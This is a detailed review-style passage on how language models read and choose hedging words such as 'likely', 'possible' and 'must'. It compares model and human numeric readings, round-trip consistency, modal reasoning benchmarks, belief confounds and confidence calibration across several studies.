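Most experiments on language models have tested words such as "likely", for which psychologists had already collected people's numeric estimates, rather than "must". Until a few years ago, models did badly. Sileo and Moens (2022), in *Probing neural language models for understanding of words of estimative probability*, tested GPT-2 and RoBERTa, two small models from 2019. They took pairs of statements for which people had estimated how probable the second was given the first. They then wrote two versions of the second statement, one with a hedge that matched the human estimate and one with a hedge at least 40 percentage points off.

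GPT-2 gave the fitting version the higher score 46% of the time and RoBERTa 53%. Guessing would get 50%, and two human annotators got about 90%. RoBERTa reached 84% after training on such examples, so the task was learnable, but these models had learned very little about it from ordinary text. Today's much larger models give percentages close to human ones when asked directly what a hedge stands for.

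### Eleven words and 19 models

Petridis and colleagues asked 19 models to give a number for each of 11 expressions. Each model answered ten times per expression, at its default setting for randomness. Eight of the expressions form pairs of opposites ("certain" and "impossible", "very likely" and "very unlikely", "likely" and "unlikely", "probable" and "improbable"), and the other three are "even chance", "possible" and "almost certain". Eleven of the models came from OpenAI and ranged from GPT-4o to GPT-5.5, three were Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models, and five were models from Google, Meta, Mistral AI and Alibaba that anyone can download.

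The researchers explained in the prompt that 0 means the event will definitely not happen, 50 is a coin flip and 100 means it will definitely happen. They also stressed that a higher number means more likely, because some models had reversed the scale in early trials. They compared the answers with the human averages from Mosteller and Youtz's 20 pooled studies.

On average, the models ranked the expressions in the same order as people did. They also gave "impossible", "even chance" and "certain" almost exactly the human values, with hardly any variation. Those three matches aren't very informative, since the prompt practically states the answers. The match on words like "very likely" is more impressive because the prompt doesn't hint at their values.

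The largest difference was for "possible", which averaged about 51% among the models and about 37% among people. Duan and colleagues likewise report that models often attach less uncertainty to "possible" than people do. But human answers cluster near 0% and near 50%, so 51% is closer than 37% to what many people say. The models' average differs mainly from the answers of people who take "possible" to mean a small chance. Estimates also varied more between models for "possible" than for any other word.

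### Are the models' numbers too high?

Apart from the three fixed points, the models tended to give higher numbers than people did for both positive and negative words, and both differences were statistically significant. Adding the numbers for opposite words gives a rough idea of how large these differences were.

| Pair of opposites | People's total | Models' total | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
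| Impossible and certain | 98 | 99.9 | 1.9 |
| Very unlikely and very likely | 93 | 95.7 | 2.7 |
| Improbable and probable | 84 | 91.3 | 7.3 |
| Unlikely and likely | 85 | 95.7 | 10.7 |

The human totals are all below 100, and the models' totals are closer to 100. This could be because models treat opposites more logically than people do, but it could also be because they give higher numbers for both words in a pair. For "unlikely" and "likely", the models' numbers are on average a little over five points higher per word than people's.

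The choice of benchmark may explain part of this. The models' total of 95.7 for "likely" and "unlikely" falls between the totals of about 92 and 97 from two newer surveys of people. For this pair, models may match recent human answers better than they match the older benchmark. Petridis and colleagues acknowledge that people's readings may have changed since Mosteller and Youtz collected their studies.

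Petridis and colleagues say in their abstract that models have a systematic upward bias for negative expressions such as "unlikely". Their tests support a bias for negative words, but don't establish that it is larger than the bias for positive words. The upward bias was on average 2.1 points larger for negative words than for positive words, but only 0.9 points larger for the median model. The difference was right at the usual cut-off for significance in one test (p = 0.05) and just missed it in another (p = 0.067). It was no longer significant when the prompt also asked for reasons. Petridis and colleagues call the asymmetry "suggestive rather than established". Even that may be too strong, because the tests treat the 19 models as independent, although 11 come from one company and probably share much of their training.

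A shift of a few points could still mislead someone. Suppose a model means 25% by "unlikely" and a patient takes it to mean 18%. The patient will be too reassured if the model writes that side effects are unlikely, and too pessimistic if it writes that recovery is unlikely. Petridis and colleagues warn about both cases. Their warning holds only if models choose hedges to match the numbers they give when asked, and GPT-4o's use of "very likely" suggests that they may not.

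### What happened when models gave reasons

In a second version of the prompt, Petridis and colleagues asked for a number and a short paragraph of reasons. Each model's ten answers for a word usually became more alike, but the numbers stayed higher than people's, and the models differed more from one another than before. Two of the small models, Qwen 14B and Llama 3 8B, gave numbers further from the human values for "possible" and "probable" than they had without reasons.

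Some models answered less consistently when they had to explain their answers. GPT-5.4 nano, the smallest model of its generation, had usually put "impossible" near zero. When an explanation was required, it sometimes answered 50, citing a lack of context, and at least once it reversed the scale and answered 90. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B sometimes answered a different question. For "almost certain", it once estimated the probability that someone would type the exact text of the prompt, and gave 1%.

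Several larger models, including GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.4, also became much less consistent on "possible", although they hardly varied on other words. Petridis and colleagues suggest that giving reasons led these models to consider more than one meaning of the word and settle on different ones in different trials. That would resemble the split among people, but the researchers didn't test whether the answers formed two clusters.

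The format of the prompt may have limited the effect of the reasons. It asked for a field called "number" followed by a field called "reason", so a model that fills these in order writes the number first and can only use the reasons to justify it. Some of the newer models can work through a problem before they start their visible answer, but the small ones mostly can't. Asking for the reasons first might have had a different effect.

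### From a number to a word and back

To check whether a model's word choices agree with its readings, Petridis and colleagues drew 30 whole numbers at random from 0 to 100, had each model turn them into words or short phrases, and then had it turn those back into numbers. They repeated each round trip five times, for a total of 150 per model, and averaged the distances between the first and last numbers:

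$$\text{average error} = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{i=1}^{150} |x_i - \hat{x}_i|$$

where $x_i$ is the starting number and $\hat{x}_i$ is the number that comes back.

Random answers between 0 and 100 would be off by about 33 on average. A model that ignores the starting number and always answers 50 would have an average error of 25, because the distance from the starting number to 50 is spread evenly between 0 and 50. A model with an average error above 25 therefore does worse than one that always answers 50.

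We also need to know how good a score is possible. A model that has only a few phrases for probabilities will make errors even if it uses them perfectly consistently. Suppose that only $k$ different numbers ever come back. The best arrangement is to divide the scale into $k$ equal parts and return the midpoint of whichever part contains the starting number. Each part is $100/k$ wide, so the starting number is at most $50/k$ from the midpoint, and on average half of that:

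$$\text{floor}(k) = \frac{1}{2} \times \frac{50}{k} = \frac{25}{k}$$

With four values (12.5, 37.5, 62.5 and 87.5), the floor is 6.25. With one value, it is 25, the score for always answering 50.

GPT-5.5 had the lowest error of the 19 models, at 4.49. It returned 15 different values, so its floor is 25/15, or 1.67. The remaining 2.82 points could come from inconsistency or from the uneven spacing of English phrases along the scale. The table compares it with some of the other models. For the last column, the researchers shuffled each model's returned numbers 5,000 times and counted how often the shuffled pairs had an error as low as the real one.

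| Model | Different values returned | Floor | Average error | Shuffles that did as well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 1.67 | 4.49 | under 0.01% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 9 | 2.78 | 6.02 | under 0.01% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14 | 1.79 | 15.02 | under 0.01% |
| Gemma 4 8B | 20 | 1.25 | 20.69 | under 0.01% |
| Qwen 14B | 8 | 3.12 | 26.31 | 0.01% |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 10 | 2.50 | 26.77 | under 0.01% |
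| Mistral 7B | 8 | 3.12 | 27.01 | 10% |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 | 2.08 | 27.71 | 0.9% |

The last four models did worse than they would have by always answering 50, but only Mistral 7B was clearly indistinguishable from chance. With 19 models, a few will look better than chance by luck. Llama 3 8B is borderline because its result passes one correction for this but not a stricter one.

GPT-5.4 nano can do worse than a constant answer of 50 and still be better than chance. An answer of 50 is never more than 50 points off, while an extreme answer can be much further off. A model that returned 10 or 90 at random would have an average error of 41. An error of 27 from a model that gives extreme answers can therefore mean that it follows the starting number to some extent but sometimes gets it badly wrong.

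A model can return many different values because it chooses phrases inconsistently, rather than because it has a rich vocabulary. Gemma 4 8B returned more distinct values than GPT-5.5, but it also chose about three different phrases, on average, in five attempts at the same starting number. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.5 nearly always chose the same phrase. Switching between "likely" and "probable" does little harm if the model gives both words the same number. GPT-5.4 nano chose its phrases about as consistently as the average model, so its errors came mostly from turning phrases back into numbers.

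Larger models usually did better than smaller ones from the same family. The average error was 5.0 for GPT-5.4, 9.0 for its mini version and 26.8 for nano. For Google's Gemma 4, it was 7.6 for the 26B version and 20.7 for the 8B one. However, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than the larger Opus. Companies often use small models where speed or cost is important, and hedges from these models are harder to interpret.

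A model could make a perfect round trip without using words as people do. If it wrote "unlikely" for 80% and then read "unlikely" as 80%, its error would be zero. The test therefore has to be combined with a comparison to human readings, and the larger models did well on both.

### Hedges in sentences, in English and Chinese

Tang, Shen and Kejriwal (2024), in *An Evaluation of Estimative Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, later published in the journal *npj Complexity*, put the 17 phrases from Fagen-Ulmschneider's survey into short sentences. They typically gave a model a statement such as "They will probably launch before us" and asked it for the probability that this would happen. The models they tested are now old, and include OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and the Chinese company Baidu's ERNIE 4.0.

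In the 2024 preprint, GPT-3.5's answers differed significantly from those of the 123 survey respondents on 11 of the 17 phrases, and GPT-4's differed on 12. GPT-4's median differed from the human median by 15 points for "likely" and by 10 points for "probable", "unlikely", "we doubt" and "little chance". It matched the human median for "almost certain", "highly likely" and "about even". Although GPT-4 was the more capable model, GPT-3.5 was closer to people in most comparisons.

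Tang and colleagues' results sound less favourable than those of Petridis and colleagues, but the two studies set different standards. Tang and colleagues tested whether a model's answers could have come from the same distribution as people's, and a model can fail that test even when its answers are within the normal human range. *We studied chatbots and language and saw a huge problem* (Kejriwal, 2026), an article about the study, gives the example of a model that uses "likely" to mean 80% while a reader takes it to mean 65%, but two people could easily differ by as much.

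The survey and model data also aren't fully comparable. The survey data show how much people differ from one another, whereas the model data show how much one model's answers change from sentence to sentence. The people surveyed had judged the phrases without these sentences. And because the prompt called for the model's own estimate of the event's probability, the model's beliefs about launches or film festivals could affect the answer.

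Tang and colleagues also tried sentences about "he" or "she", such as "She probably takes the bus to work." Each model gave almost the same numbers for both pronouns. Its answers varied less than for the other sentences, and for some phrases a model gave the same number every time. Kejriwal reports that estimates often became more rigid when "he" changed to "she", and attributes this to bias in the training data. In the preprint, however, the answers varied less with both pronouns. This may be because all the sentences with "he" or "she" were about personal habits, while the others covered topics ranging from military airfields to charity galas.

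Changing the language had larger effects on some phrases. When Tang and colleagues translated the prompts into Chinese, the median for "highly likely" changed by 10 points for both GPT models, while the median for "we doubt" changed by 40 points for GPT-4 and 65 for GPT-3.5. ERNIE was trained mostly on Chinese text, and its median for "we doubt" was 40 points from the human median, although it was fairly close on the other phrases.

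Translation may explain this outlier. The usual Chinese verb for "doubt", *huáiyí*, can also mean "suspect", and "we suspect they will launch before us" suggests a high probability. The human numbers all came from an English-language survey, so we can't tell from the study whether the models' Chinese answers match what Chinese speakers mean. The study does show that a table of English hedges shouldn't be applied to a model's answers in another language.

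### From data to a word

Tang and colleagues also had GPT-4 choose hedges based on raw data, rather than on a stated probability as in the round-trip test. In one prompt, they gave it the heights of 20 specimens and asked it to complete a sentence about whether the next one would be below 99. The options were "is almost certainly", "is likely to be", "is maybe", "is unlikely to be" and "is almost certainly not". Twelve of the 20 heights (60%) were below 99, so the correct option was "is maybe", which covered 41 to 61% in the answer key.

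The researchers varied the data, the range and the number of options to produce 360 prompts, and checked the answers in four ways:

- **Opposites:** If "below 99" gets "likely", "above 99" should get "unlikely".
- **Order:** As the range shrinks from "below 99" to "below 80", the hedge should never get stronger.
- **Fit:** The hedge should match the share of the sample that is in the range.
- **Change:** When the correct hedge changes from one range to the next, the model's hedge should change in the same direction, and when it stays the same, so should the model's.

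GPT-4 did better than random guessing on all four checks and had a nearly perfect score for order. But it got that score largely by repeating the same hedge for every range, which never breaks the ordering rule. It did much worse on the check for change, which penalises this repetition. Telling the model to calculate the probability first significantly improved only the fit.

The answer key is stricter than most readers would be. A sample share of 60% is one point below the boundary with "likely", so "likely" would count as wrong, although few people would object to it. GPT-4 also dates from 2023, and newer models are far better at calculation, so its scores are weak evidence of how they would do. The check for order is still useful as a warning, because a model that uses "maybe" for everything can look consistent while giving the user no information.

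### "Must", "might" and "should"

Petridis and colleagues used 11 expressions and Tang and colleagues used 17, but neither set includes any of these three words. Researchers have tested models on "must" and "might", but mostly by asking which conclusions follow from them rather than what percentages they convey.

Holliday, Mandelkern and Zhang (2024), in *Conditional and Modal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave 29 models questions about inferences with "if", "must" and "might". The best model got 89.5% of the uncontroversial questions right. Almost all the models accepted some clear fallacies, including inferences like "the coin might land heads and it might land tails, so it might land both ways at once".

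The models generally treated "Sue might not have been at the wedding" and "It's not the case that Sue must have been at the wedding" as equivalent, as most theorists do. But many models didn't apply this equivalence consistently. Given that if Mary was at the wedding, Sue must have been there too, many accepted "It's not the case that Sue must have been there" as proof that Mary wasn't there. Some of them rejected the same conclusion when the premise was "Sue might not have been there". People tend to reject both arguments, since not knowing whether Sue came doesn't show that Mary stayed away.

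These models are from 2024 or earlier. *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (Hasan, Greff and Grissom, 2026) tested 29 models, including some much newer ones such as Claude Opus 4.7. A typical prompt gives the premise that Savir must be at a party, and the model has to answer whether he will probably be there. The researchers turned off the models' step-by-step reasoning where they could, so the results show their immediate answers. The table gives the accuracy for five of the inferences, averaged over all models and ways of asking.

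| Inference | Does it follow? | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| From "probably" to "might" | Yes | 74% |
| From "must" to "probable" | Yes | 63% |
| From "probably" to "certain" | No | 68% |
| From "might" to "probable" | No | 45% |
| From "A is probable" and "B is probable" to "A and B is probable" | No | 43% |

Hasan and colleagues found that many models prefer one answer regardless of the question. The smallest Qwen 3 model accepted 99.7% of the valid inferences in plainly worded questions, but rejected only 3% of the invalid ones. To expose such models, the researchers measured each model's accuracy separately on questions where the correct answer is "yes" and questions where it is "no", then used the lower figure as its score. A model that always answers "yes" scores zero, and guessing scores 50%. Only nine of the 29 models scored above 50%, and the best reached 67.5%.

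The researchers conclude that models can't make basic inferences of this kind reliably, but the wording of the questions explains much of the best models' poor results. Half of the questions were negated, as in "Does it not follow that…?", and accuracy on those was only 29%. In everyday English, answering "yes" to such a question usually means that it does follow, but under the answer key "yes" means that it doesn't. Hasan and colleagues acknowledge the ambiguity. On questions without negation, Google's Gemma 4 31B got about 98% right for both valid and invalid inferences, and Claude Opus 4.7 got 89% and 87%. Most of the smaller models, though, clearly showed the bias towards one answer on these questions too.

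Two of the inferences have their own problems. "Savir must be at the party" can mean that he is obliged to go, especially when the question is whether he *will* be there. Being obliged to go doesn't make it probable that he will, so a model that reads the sentence this way could reasonably answer "no".

The other problem is with the last row of the table. In one version, it is probable that Savir will attend an event and probable that he will give a presentation, and the model has to deny that he will probably do both. Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave the expected answer 56% of the time, compared with 96% when the question was about two people going to the same party. But if the presentation is at the event, Savir can't give it without attending, so the chance of both is the chance of the presentation, and "yes" is a sensible answer.

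Testing whether models infer "probable" from "must" also can't show whether they take "must" to claim certainty, because the inference is valid on the certainty account, the threshold account and, as long as things are probably normal, the normality account. It would be more informative to test whether models infer "certain" from "must", or whether they accept "It must be from the 60s, but it's possible that it isn't", as people did in Del Pinal and Waldon's experiments.

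*Logical forms complement probability in understanding language model (and human) performance* (2025) reports that models tend to answer "no" to yes-or-no questions about necessity, while people don't, which is another reason to be careful with such questions. That study concerned what is necessarily true rather than what the evidence supports, so the result may not apply to "It must be raining." In *Representations of Fact, Fiction and Forecast in Large Language Models*, Li, Vrazitulis and Schlangen (2025) used short stories to test whether models produce the right epistemic expressions for the evidence, and found the models' ability limited and not robust.

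Researchers have studied "should" even less. Neither Holliday and colleagues nor Hasan and colleagues included it, and there seems to be no published test that asks models for a percentage for either "should" or "must". Adding the two words to Petridis and colleagues' prompt wouldn't be enough, because a model shown "should" on its own couldn't tell whether it meant an expectation or a duty, or judge how often things go normally. A better test would use full sentences and change one fact at a time. For example, researchers could tell a model about Del Pinal's marble-picking robot and about a random draw from an urn, with a 5% chance of a black marble in both cases. If the model used "must" for the robot but "almost certainly" for the urn, it would match the human pattern, which a single number for "must" can't capture.

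## Does a model's own belief change how it reads someone else's hedge?

Petridis and colleagues asked models what "likely" means without attaching the word to a claim. In ordinary use, a hedge comes with a claim, which the model may already believe or disbelieve. Belem, Kelly and colleagues (2024), in *Perceptions of Linguistic Uncertainty by Language Models and Humans*, asked ChatGPT to write headlines for two short passages with the same structure. In one, scientists thought it "probable" that human activities are the main driver of climate change. In the other, they thought it "probable" that early vaccination increases the chances of autism, which is false. ChatGPT wrote that scientists "conclude" that humans are the main cause of climate change, but that a study "suggests" a "possible link" between vaccination and autism. When asked directly, ChatGPT agreed with the climate claim and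 disagreed with the vaccine claim.

### Asking what the speaker thinks

Belem and colleagues measured this effect with sentences such as "Sonia believes it is unlikely it will rain today." The reader has to say how probable Sonia thinks rain is, using a multiple of 5 from 0 to 100. The reader's own opinion about the weather shouldn't affect the answer.

The researchers combined 14 expressions, from "almost certain" to "highly unlikely", with 60 statements that a reader cannot check, such as a claim that the speaker's boss owns a blue car. Ninety-four people in the United States each rated 28 of these sentences, two for each expression. Their answers are the baseline for the rest of the study.

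Another 60 statements could be checked for truth. The researchers took 30 easy trivia questions and wrote one true and one false statement from each, such as "New York is known as the Big Apple" and "New York is known as the Big Orange". A different group of 89 people rated sentences containing these statements. Ten models from 2024 or earlier rated sentences with both the checkable and the uncheckable statements, including OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o, Google's Gemini and two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.

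The design assumes that the models can distinguish true trivia statements from false ones, which the researchers checked for four models. GPT-4 and GPT-4o answered "unknown" for at least 99% of the uncheckable statements and correctly classified at least 93% of both the true and the false ones. Gemini did worst, but correctly classified 83% of the false ones.

### How a model can be more typical than a person

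The main score, proportional agreement, is the share of baseline answers that match a given answer to the same expression. Suppose 40% of people read "likely" as 70, 30% as 75, 20% as 80 and 10% as 60. An answer of 70 then scores 40%, and an answer of 60 scores 10%. The researchers average these scores over all answers and expressions.

This measure favours readers who always give the most common answer. In the example, a model that always says 70 scores 40%. People who answer as the group does score less on average, because some of them give the rarer answers:

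$$0.4^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.30$$

The model therefore scores 10 points higher than the average person, even though nobody has misunderstood the word. In general, if $p_k$ is the share of people who give answer $k$, the average person scores $\sum_k p_k^2$, which is at most the largest $p_k$.

Seven of the ten models scored significantly higher than individual people on the uncheckable statements. The table shows some of the results, where the spread is the width of the range containing the middle 50% of answers, averaged over the expressions.

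| Reader | Agreement, uncheckable statements | Spread in points, uncheckable statements | Agreement, checkable statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the most common human answer | 27.6% | 0 | 27.6% |
| GPT-4 | 24.4% | 1.2 | 22.1% |
| Llama 3 70B | 23.6% | 1.9 | 18.9% |
| GPT-3.5 | 19.7% | 4.6 | 15.3% |
| GPT-4o | 18.9% | 3.9 | 15.2% |
| Llama 3 8B | 17.8% | 15.4 | 10.1% |
| Individual people | 17.6% | 15.0 | 16.7% |
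| OLMo 7B | 11.1% | 36.5 | 7.6% |

GPT-4 gave almost the same number every time it saw the same expression, which helps explain its high score. Llama 3 8B's answers varied about as much as people's, and it scored about the same as an individual person.

The researchers also narrowed the models' answers by taking only the most probable number each time. When they used the full probabilities from three OpenAI models instead, agreement fell to 16.4% for GPT-3.5 and 12.9% for GPT-4o, both below the human score, but didn't change for GPT-4. Some of GPT-4o's fall may be an artefact, because the method counted any probability that the model would start its reply with a word instead of a number as a wrong answer.

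The seven models still read hedges much as people do. Their average answer for each expression was typically 4 to 7 points from the human average, and a narrow spread of answers can't by itself produce averages that close.

Maloney, Dal Martello and colleagues (2024) found a similar result with 50 people and 23 phrases in *A comparison of human and GPT-4 use of probabilistic phrases*. They measured how far each person's numbers were from everyone else's, and GPT-4's numbers were closer to people's than the median participant's. This measure also favours a reader whose answers are near the middle of the group. GPT-4's numbers were somewhat more extreme than people's. Where its numbers for two phrases differed by 10 points, people's medians typically differed by about 8.

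Maloney and colleagues also varied the context. Half the people imagined a doctor describing the chance of a headache as a side effect, and half imagined a financial consultant describing the chance that investments would rise. The context made little difference to people's or GPT-4's estimates, with a few exceptions. GPT-4 put "low risk" at 10% for the headache but at 85% for the investments, with the explanation that "low risk" investments are likely to do well. It also put "not certain" at 95% in the medical context, but this answer didn't recur in four repeat runs. Neither context shows whether GPT-4's own beliefs affect its readings, because it had no reason to think the patient would get a headache or the investments would rise.

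### Lower numbers for false statements

Belem and colleagues found that all ten models agreed less with the baseline when the statements could be checked. Their agreement fell by an average of 4.3 points, compared with 0.9 for people. Only four models still scored higher than individual people.

The researchers also compared answers for true and false statements, because lower agreement doesn't show which way the answers moved. Across the six models with the highest agreement, the average answer was 7.0 points lower for false statements. For example, a model might put Sonia's confidence at 75% if she thinks it "likely" that New York is known as the Big Apple, but at 68% if she thinks it "likely" that the city is known as the Big Orange. People's answers were also lower for false statements, but by much less.

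The gap was 49.5 points for "possible" but about 5.7 for "uncertain", and it tended to be larger for positive words such as "likely" than for their negative counterparts. If the 49.5 is an average over the same six models, "possible" alone accounts for about 3.5 points (49.5/14) of the overall 7.0-point gap, and the other 13 expressions have an average gap of only 3.7 points.

To see whether the result depended on the trivia questions, the researchers tested the models on 400 more statements from school science questions, half of them true. All the models except the smallest, Gemma 2B, again gave significantly higher numbers for true statements. The gaps ranged from 5.9 points for OLMo 7B to 17.3 for Llama 3 70B.

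These figures are hard to reconcile with the first experiment, where the paper says the gaps were larger. Llama 3 70B was one of the six models behind the 7.0-point average, and even if the other five had gaps of only 5.9 points, the new average would be 7.8. The three OpenAI models also had gaps of 11 to 28 points on the trivia statements when the researchers used the models' full probabilities. The evidence therefore supports the direction of the effect well, but not its size.

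The human effect may also be larger than measured. To exclude careless participants, the researchers dropped anyone whose answers hardly followed the usual order of the expressions. This filter would also remove people who ignored the hedge and reported their own belief in the statement, which is the mistake the experiment was meant to detect. It removed five of 99 people in the first group and ten of 99 in the group with checkable statements. If five of those ten had answered 100 for every true statement and 0 for every false one, including them would add about five points to the human gap. The people removed may simply have been careless, but the researchers did not apply this filter to the models.

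### Is it a mistake to use background knowledge?

Belem and colleagues interpret the gap as a failure of theory of mind (the ability to work out what someone else thinks), in which the models confuse their own belief with the speaker's. But a sensible reader could also give different numbers for true and false statements. Most people know that New York is called the Big Apple, so if Sonia says this is "possible", she may well be fairly sure of it and just be speaking cautiously. If she says it is "possible" that New York is called the Big Orange, she has probably never heard the name and is only declining to rule it out.

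A standard rule for rational listeners makes this precise. *Assertion and Belief* (2026), a paper about how language models handle sentences such as "It's raining, but I don't believe it", uses a version of the rule. Applied to hedges, it is

$$\Pr(b \mid \text{hedge}) \propto \Pr(b) \times \Pr(\text{hedge} \mid b)$$

where $b$ is the speaker's degree of belief. The first factor is how plausible it is that the speaker has that degree of belief, before we hear the hedge. The second is how likely a speaker with that belief is to choose the hedge.

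Suppose Sonia is either 80% or 30% sure of a statement. For a well-known truth, the reader thinks there is an 80% chance that she is in the more confident state. For a falsehood, the reader thinks there is only a 20% chance. Suppose also that speakers are equally likely to say "possible" in both states, but 50 times as likely to say "likely" when they are 80% sure. The rule then gives these average estimates of Sonia's confidence:

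| Hedge | True statement | False statement | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible | 70% | 40% | 30 |
| Likely | 80% | 76% | 4 |

The numbers are invented, but they show why a rational reader could have a much larger gap for "possible" than for "likely". A vague word gives little information about how sure the speaker is, so the reader relies more on background knowledge. The rule also limits how much background knowledge can change the reading. If no speaker who is 10% sure would say "likely", a rational reader won't take "likely" to mean 10%, however absurd the statement is.

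People also seem to reason about the speaker when they interpret statements about beliefs. In *Grounding Language about Belief in a Bayesian Theory-of-Mind*, Ying, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2024) found that a computer model that infers a person's goals, beliefs and plans from their actions predicted people's judgements of such statements much better than models that leave out other minds. Reasoning about the speaker may partly explain why people read the same hedge as a higher probability for common events than for rare ones, since a listener can reasonably assume that a weather forecaster knows how often it snows in April.

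Even so, the models' gap would cause problems when their job is to report what someone else said. The people in the experiment knew most of the same trivia but let it change their reading of the hedges much less, so a model that adjusts more will misrepresent the speaker to them. If a model weakens an expert's "probable" because it doubts the claim, a reader who shares the doubt may discount the claim a second time. A model with outdated knowledge may also weaken a finding just because it is new. For the passage about vaccines, a model would do better to report that the scientists said "probable" and then add that other evidence contradicts them.

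The experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from confusion and how much from inference, because the truth of a trivia statement affects both what the model believes and what the speaker probably believes. To separate the two, researchers could give the model information that the speaker lacks. For example, they could tell the model that a face-down card is red, while Sonia, who hasn't seen it, says it is "possible" that the card is red. Sonia's confidence doesn't depend on the card's colour, so if the model gave a higher number when told the card was red than when told it was black, it would be confusing its knowledge with hers.

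Psychologists use a similar design in false-belief tasks, where a character doesn't know that someone has moved an object. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that only 34% of 41 models with downloadable weights were sensitive to what the character knew, although larger models did better. Many of these models would therefore probably fail the card test too.

### Do newer models do the same?

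No one seems to have published a replication of Belem and colleagues' experiment using models from 2025 or 2026. Related studies suggest that newer models' own beliefs still interfere, but perhaps less when the speaker is a third person.

One of these studies, by James Zou and colleagues, tested whether 24 models would acknowledge that someone holds a belief. According to Nature Asia's press release, *Language models cannot reliably distinguish belief from knowledge and fact* (2025), models released since May 2024 were 34.3% less likely to acknowledge a user's false belief ("I believe that…") than a true one. For a third person's beliefs ("Mary believes that…"), these newer models' accuracy fell by only 1.6%, compared with 15.5% for older models.

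Belem and colleagues' sentences also describe a third person's beliefs, so newer models might have a smaller gap on their task. But yes-or-no questions are a less sensitive test, because a model can agree that Mary believes something and still put her confidence 10 points too low. The results for first-person beliefs are more worrying for chatbots, since users often hedge their own claims.

Nguyen and Salim (2026), in *Whether LLMs Can Navigate Beliefs and Facts*, studied why models fail to acknowledge users' beliefs. They asked ten models with downloadable weights questions such as "I suppose that X. Do I suppose that X?", where the right answer is always yes. Average accuracy was 28 points higher for true claims than for false ones with "I believe" and 50 points higher with "I vaguely remember", but 14 points lower with "I seriously doubt". This reversal suggests that the models were often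 basing their answers on the claim itself, since a model that treats the claim as true may answer that there is nothing to doubt.

The models' written reasoning supports this. In about 43% of the sampled responses, the model mainly checked whether the claim was true. On false claims, these responses were right 25% of the time, compared with 76% for the others. When Nguyen and Salim told the models not to fact-check, average accuracy on false claims with "believe", "think", "suppose" and "am certain" rose from 48% to 81%. Telling them to fact-check lowered it from 48% to 37%. The models could mostly do the task, but without the instruction not to fact-check, they often judged whether the claim was true instead.

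Prior beliefs can also affect a model's judgement before it has seen what the speaker said. People usually take "some of the guests left" to imply that not all of them did. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that for sentences with "some", models gave the implied belief a high score even when the researchers withheld the sentence. An instruction to focus on the speaker might not be enough to correct this, and nobody seems to have tested whether it would shrink the gap in how models read "possible".

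## Do a model's hedges match its stated and measured confidence?

In the round-trip test, models started from a number and chose a word to fit it. A user's question about when a bridge opened contains no such number, so a useful hedge has to depend on how reliable the model's answer is. To test whether it does, researchers compare a model's hedges with the percentages it states, how consistently it repeats its answers, and how often those answers are right.

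### Does the word agree with the percentage?

In the first experiments, models expressed confidence in either words or percentages. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words*, trained GPT-3 to follow each answer with a level such as "90% confidence" or "high confidence". These levels corresponded to well-calibrated probabilities on their maths tasks and remained moderately calibrated when the questions changed. Katherine Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, prompted chat models for a confidence score with each answer, without this training. Asking for a percentage is now the usual baseline in studies of hedging.

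The researchers taught GPT-3 to use "high confidence" as a label, so it differs from a "probably" that appears in an ordinary answer. Testing whether a model's ordinary hedges match its stated confidence requires an answer that contains a hedge and a percentage for that same answer. Few studies collect both. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) comes close, but it also uses confidence labels instead of ordinary hedges. In one experiment, models gave a label and, in a separate query about the same trial, a score from 0 to 100.

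Some evidence suggests that models overstate their confidence more in numbers than in words. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) tested one model in scenarios that called for certainty and others that called for doubt. When the scenario called for doubt, the model still expressed certainty 14% of the time in words and 80% of the time in numbers. It tended to choose 5, the top of the scale, regardless of the scenario. If its words and numbers reflected the same estimate, the two rates should be much closer. But the test covered only one model, so the gap could be specific to how that model handles short rating scales.

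Tao and colleagues compared hedges and percentages in more models. They asked the models short, difficult factual questions from SimpleQA, using three prompts. One gave only the question, one also told the model to hedge when unsure, and one asked for a percentage. A small program trained on human ratings converted each hedged sentence into a confidence score. The table gives the expected calibration error, which is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, so 0.47 means a gap of about 47 percentage points.

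| Model | Hedges, question only | Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | Percentages |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
| GPT-5 nano | 0.61 | 0.33 | 0.36 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0.70 | 0.43 | 0.72 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.68 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.69 |

Six of these seven models had a lower error with hedges than with percentages when the prompt told them to hedge. Tao and colleagues also measured discrimination, the chance that a right answer gets a higher confidence score than a wrong one, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Neither form was better for every model, since Claude Sonnet 4's discrimination was 0.82 with hedges and 0.49 with percentages, while GPT-5's was 0.53 with hedges and 0.72 with percentages.

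Claude Sonnet 4's 0.82 may partly reflect its refusals rather than its choice of hedges. Tao and colleagues counted a refusal to answer as zero confidence, so a model raises its score by refusing questions it would have got wrong. The human ratings behind the scores also vary less than real readers' interpretations do. For each confidence level, the researchers kept only ratings within one standard deviation of the average, which left 12,762 out of 50,000 and removed most sentences that people interpret in very different ways. Because each prompt produced its own answers, we also can't tell from the comparison whether a model's word and percentage conflict on any particular answer.

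Stated percentages can also disagree with measured confidence. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' stated scores with confidence estimated from their behaviour on 831 test items. With a cut-off of 0.5 for "high" confidence, 90 items had low stated and high measured confidence, and nine had the reverse. The cut-off caused most of this difference, because in eight of the nine test conditions the stated score never rose above 0.5, so the difference is weak evidence that the models understate their confidence.

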